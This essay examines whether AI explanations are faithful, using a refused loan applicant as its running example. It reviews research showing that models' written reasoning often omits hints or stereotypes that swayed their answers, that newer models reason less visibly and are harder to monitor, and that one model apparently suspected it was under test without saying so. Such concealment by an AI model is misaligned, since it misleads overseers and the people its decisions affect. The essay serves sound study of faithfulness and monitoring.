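An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person who reads it, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, which the reader usually can't see. The rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia was faithful to the model that produced it, but so implausible that the researchers asked the doctors about it. If a language model had rewritten the rule to sound sensible, perhaps by adding that people with asthma are used to managing their breathing, the researchers might never have asked.

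Some researchers nevertheless want to prioritise plausibility in explanations for non-experts. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose systems that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Where appropriate, these systems would favour an explanation that fits the user's knowledge and situation over one that strictly matches the algorithm. They draw on research about how people explain things and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. A nurse deciding whether to follow a recommended dose may well learn more from the medical reasons for it than from a list of weights.

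Meske and colleagues mean their approach to complement technical explanations, and they suggest that a loan officer might use feature importance for regulatory compliance and more narrative explanations for applicants. This division seems wrong for a refused applicant. The nurse can reject a bad recommendation, so a good medical argument helps her even if the algorithm reached its recommendation differently. The applicant can only decide whether to accept the refusal, and a plausible story that doesn't match the bank's reasons could lead her to accept a mistake or try to fix the wrong thing.

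### Answering follow-up questions

After reading her letter, the applicant might ask, "What if I earned $60,000?" She would still be refused, with 8 + 60 + 8 = 76 points. If she then asks, "And if I also had $9,000 in my account?", the language model has to keep using the higher income. With both changes she would have 86 points and get the loan. If the model went back to her original income, it would calculate 76 points again and wrongly tell her that she would be refused.

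*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) measured errors of this kind using 343 conversation turns about a model that predicts heart disease. It tested six language models, several of them small, fast versions. When a question depended on details from earlier in the conversation, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose the right calculation 94.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 60.5%. When a question did not say which patient it was about, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes used the record of patient 0 or 1 without saying so. A bank's assistant that did this could give the applicant the correct reasons for another person's refusal.

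The Explainability Assistant is designed so that its language model cannot misreport a result. The language model only chooses which calculation to run. A separate program runs it and shows the user the result in a fixed template, and the language model never sees that result. The language model can still choose the wrong calculation, but the user sees which one the program ran. An applicant who asked about an income of $60,000 could notice, if she looked closely, that the program had used $50,000.

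Barbu and colleagues also compared the assistant with a dashboard, a page of charts and controls that offered the same kinds of explanation. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The remaining five rated the assistant easier to use, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. Trust ratings were about the same for both.

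With the assistant, four of the five participants correctly named the input that had contributed most to one patient's prediction, but with the dashboard, all five named the input that mattered most to the model overall. Five people are too few to show that assistants work better, and the three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the two. The most useful result may be that one participant, when asked to describe the model that made the predictions, named Gemini instead of the decision tree. Gemini only ran the conversation. A loan applicant who made the same mistake might judge the bank's formula by how well its chatbot writes.

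### When the language model makes the decision

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse". If the applicant asks why it refused her, the model may write that her balance was too low. It produces this sentence as it does any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. A low balance is a common reason for refusing a loan, so the model would be likely to write this whether or not her balance affected the decision.

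Researchers can test such explanations without looking inside the model. They change a detail that should not matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that detail. The bank might change only the applicants' first names on 1,000 applications. Suppose this changes 80 decisions. Language models can give different answers to identical questions, so the bank also reruns the original applications and finds that 20 decisions change by chance. The names therefore probably caused about 60 of the 80 changes. If only four of the new explanations mention the name, about 56 people would get an explanation that leaves out what decided their case.

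This test can prove that a model's explanation leaves out an influence, but it cannot prove that the explanation is complete. An explanation that mentions the influence of a name may still omit the influence of a postcode, and the bank will find out only if somebody thinks to change the postcode too.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers, for example by showing them sample questions whose right answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the nudge. The models also justified stereotyped answers to questions about social stereotypes without mentioning the stereotype. A bank using a model to decide on loans would most need to know whether a stereotype had influenced the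 decision.

Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this text often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* put hints into questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both rates were an improvement on 2023, but still low. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

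Recent models may reveal even less in their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding measures how often a model would give a loan applicant a false reason. But if a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, what it does write is weaker evidence of how it reached a decision.

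An October 2025 paper listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states, so it is too strong to say that a model's explanation of its own output can never be faithful. But an applicant who has been refused needs to know whether the explanation she was given is faithful, and she can't learn that from evidence that models can sometimes introspect.

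### How readers respond to a model's own explanation

A language model's explanations of its own answers seem to make people more confident without making them much better informed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

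*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a question and a language model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the model's answer was right. The experiments used exam and trivia questions, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. With ordinary explanations, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 would be guessing, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

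Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically about 60 to 120 words, made people more confident than short ones did. People were least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 when no reasons were given).

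People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and their estimates improved when the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's own probability. These are old models, and most participants knew little about the exam subjects, but a refused applicant knows even less about how thousands of other borrowers behaved. A bank could apply the result by keeping its letter short and saying when the decision was close, if its model can measure that reliably.

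### Reading a model's internal activity

While a language model reads an application, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to turn these numbers into English. They take two copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, learns to describe an activation *h* in a few phrases. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction *ĥ*:

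‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

If the reconstruction closely matches the original activation, the description must contain much of its information. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

These descriptions have already helped engineers. They suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 treated some English-speaking users as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In pre-release checks, the descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their findings with independent methods, because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

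Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think this gap is fundamental. A good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, but the description may still be false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "careless with money" whenever the model registers a low balance. The reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and recover the activation perfectly, even if nothing in the model concerns carelessness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on ordinary summaries, then penalise it for straying far from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't ensure that they are true.

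*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and that training does not make these claims less frequent. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do, but also adds unsupported details. A different training method kept the gains while limiting the increase in such details, so the problem may be partly fixable.

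Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the hint test to this method. They examined whether the descriptions show that a hint misled the model, or that the model made something up without admitting it. Performance on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse. They also extended the method, for instance by combining activations from several layers, which improved the results and reduced false claims.

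Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey says it now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. Lindsey thinks improving, testing and using tools that inspect internal activity directly is more urgent because models may write out less of their reasoning in future. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

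Some people still defend full accounts of a model's activity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts, and that people can now understand most individual units even in very large models. If this is right, engineers may eventually be able to check a description of a model's activity against the units themselves.

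### Who would vouch for the text?

Suppose the bank gave the refused applicant a description of the language model's activity while it read her application: "low savings, address in a poor district, likely to default". She could check the facts about herself, and would notice if the description wrongly called her unemployed. But she couldn't tell whether that error was in the model or only in the description. She also couldn't tell whether her address had contributed to the refusal.

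Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who has read that these tools reveal a model's "true thoughts" may treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of one as proof that nothing is wrong. The second mistake could especially help a lender, which could point out that none of its descriptions mention ethnicity. This would be weak evidence that the model treats ethnic groups fairly, because the original method reads only one layer of the network and misses some of the information in it, and a model can disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes without representing ethnicity at all.

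A better check is to change a model's internal features and see how its answer changes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a feature associated with Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have refuted their explanation, whereas a good reconstruction can't show that a description is false. But this kind of work took a lot of human effort for each question, so nobody could do it for every refused loan.

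For a loan, the bank can often use a simpler intervention that needs no access to the model's internals. If a description mentions the applicant's address, the bank can change the address and run the application again, preferably several times. A changed decision would be much stronger evidence that the address mattered than the description, which would only have suggested what to test. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review, so a description that raises suspicion might be enough, even if it later turned out to be false.

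The applicant can't do any of this herself. The bank could run the test, but it is her opponent in a dispute, and if it rents the language model from another company, it may not have access to the activations. The company that built the model has that access, but it also has an interest in making the model look good. An independent auditor who could read the activations, rerun applications and publish how often the descriptions were wrong would be the most credible person to vouch for such text. The applicant would then be relying on the auditor, whom the letter could at least name.
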